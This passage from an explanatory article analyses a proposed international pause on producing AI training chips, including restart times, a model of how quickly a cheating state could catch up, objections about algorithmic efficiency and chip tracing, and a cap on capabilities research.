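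A two-year design period would therefore be difficult, and a four-year one much more so. Governments could avoid the gap by delaying the halt until the chips had been designed, but a two-year delay would leave them with four times as much training-capable hardware to register and withdraw.

### Restarting production

How hard the pause would be to end depends on what happens to the factories. Under this plan, the logic fabs would keep running by making inference-only chips, so they would retain their staff and yields. They could return to an old Nvidia design within months, and the first chips would be finished about five months after the first wafers.

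HBM lines are more at risk. If the new chips needed no HBM, memory makers would probably convert those lines to ordinary DRAM and sell or scrap the stacking tools. Getting new chips with HBM would then take about a year and a half, the same as for a state that had no stacking lines when it broke MIRI's treaty. Stacking engineers would also have moved to other jobs, and their successors would have to learn the small adjustments that give a good yield. A complete shutdown of the fabs would make restarting even harder, as TSMC's slow start in Arizona suggests.

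A slow restart makes the pause more credible in one way, because if both countries have given up their old chips and stacking lines, neither can gain a quick lead the week after leaving it.

In Gan's model, the country that is behind starts six months back and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The leader has that long to notice a secret programme and respond. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, this time falls to 5.74 months after two years. Gan calculates that an agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while the leader has at least 6.89 months, which stops being true after 18.9 months. Halving the monitoring costs extends the agreement to 31.8 months, still far short of ten years. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but they support halting chip production as well as training, because a growing stock of training-capable chips would then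 no longer speed up a cheater's progress.

But a slow restart hurts a country that discovers cheating. If a rival has hidden some of its old chips and the country has scrapped its own, the country would have to wait at least five months for new ones. That leaves at most seven of Gan's 12 months, almost exactly the minimum. If the country's HBM lines were gone too, it could not respond in time.

The two countries would also restart at different speeds because the United States depends more on factories abroad, so American negotiators would have reason to demand a reserve of working chips. The scientific preserves might serve as that reserve, but any reserve big enough for responding to a violation would also tempt a country to cheat by using it.

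### Objections and the authors' replies

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to a ten-year pause. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate the running of models, repeats the estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. Over ten years, that would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000. A run like Astra's would then need about seven H100s instead of 400,000, too few to require registration under MIRI's draft treaty.

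Mint accepts much of this. It says the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient, and that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need training-capable chips to test their ideas. If it improved by only 1.5 times a year, the hardware requirement would fall by a factor of 58 over ten years, to about 7,000 H100s, which inspectors would have some chance of finding. The ten-year figure therefore depends on slowing research as well as hardware.

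Existing models can also become more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* describes how models trained with modest computing power can match leading ones by reasoning for longer, making repeated attempts or working within software that lets them act as agents. Inference-only chips would make these methods cheaper. The safety standards Holliday mentions would help only if regulators tested each model with as much computing power as its users could later afford.

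The authors respond to concerns about evasion by arguing that AI chips can be traced. Fithian told Nautilus that companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities because doing so saves them a lot of money. Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, is less optimistic about existing chips but describes new production as much easier to track.

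On the estimate above, even 0.1% comes to 46,000 H100-equivalents, several times the 10,000 used earlier to define a breakout. Fithian answers that a cheater would need far more than that to advance the frontier. For now that seems right, since repeating Astra's training with 46,000 H100s would take roughly three to four years. But if training became three times more efficient each year, after about two years the same chips could do it in five months. The paper lists an incomplete census of old chips among the reasons a pause might fail.

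Fithian and Holliday recognize that a superpower might openly refuse to pause, not just cheat in secret. Fithian says such a country could be slowed "a lot" but would be much harder to stop. In Mint, the two argue that governments would have a reason not to defect because they would be playing a repeated game, in which a quick gain could lead to larger losses later if the agreement collapsed. This argument is less persuasive if a government expects its quick gain to be decisive and permanent, which is what some officials hope for from advanced AI.

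The hardwired pause would cost the economy less than a complete halt. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* proposed stopping all production of AI accelerators for training data centres, and acknowledged that this would disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other scientific computing. The hardwired pause would protect the business of running AI models, but most inference-only chips would be useless for weather models, so the preserves would have to be big enough for that work too.

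Krueger says the plan would not wreck the American economy. That is plausible if inference-only chips arrive within a year or two, but much less so if they take four. Investors who paid for data centres expecting ever better models would lose money in either case. The authors also warn that the companies with approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. They answer the complaint that the pause would slow AI by saying that slowing it is the aim.

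Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. Krueger thinks it is growing and notes that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November 2026. But a vote against a nearby data centre is weak evidence of support for a ten-year halt, since many voters objected to electricity prices.

### A faster way to slow research

Governments could slow AI sooner by limiting what companies do with the chips they have. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed capping the share of computing power that developers use for capabilities research. The group estimates that this would gain about a year. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter limit, requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, as a stopgap until governments have rules under which training can resume.

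Such a cap could take effect within days, because a company can move its chips from research to customers by changing the software they run. The cap would require no new chip design, and customers would get more computing power.

The cap would have to be strict to gain a year. In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for research, so a company that cut its research share by three quarters would still progress half as fast. At full speed, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field takes 18 months in the model. Cutting the research share from 50% to 12.5% for that whole period would add about nine months. Adding 12 months would require cutting the share to about 8%.

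Regulators would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Chips would run much the same computations whether a company's AI agents were serving a customer or designing the next model. Inspectors would therefore need access to records of what the agents were doing. Whole training runs are easier to recognise, so a total ban on training may be simpler to enforce than a cap.

If only one country adopted the cap, it could lose its lead. In Gan's scenario, a rival that began six months behind would catch up 12 months after the leader stopped completely. If the scenario is right about China, the United States could therefore wait about a year without an agreement before China caught up.

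A cap on training is also easy to undo, and the stock of training-capable chips would keep growing under it. If the government lifted the cap after a year, researchers would have twice as many chips to train on. Halting production would prevent that growth, which is a reason to combine the two measures. Governments could cap or ban training immediately, halt production of training-capable chips soon afterwards, and use the time to design replacements. If the replacements failed, the old chips would still be available for inference, but governments would have to police every large cluster until those chips wore out.
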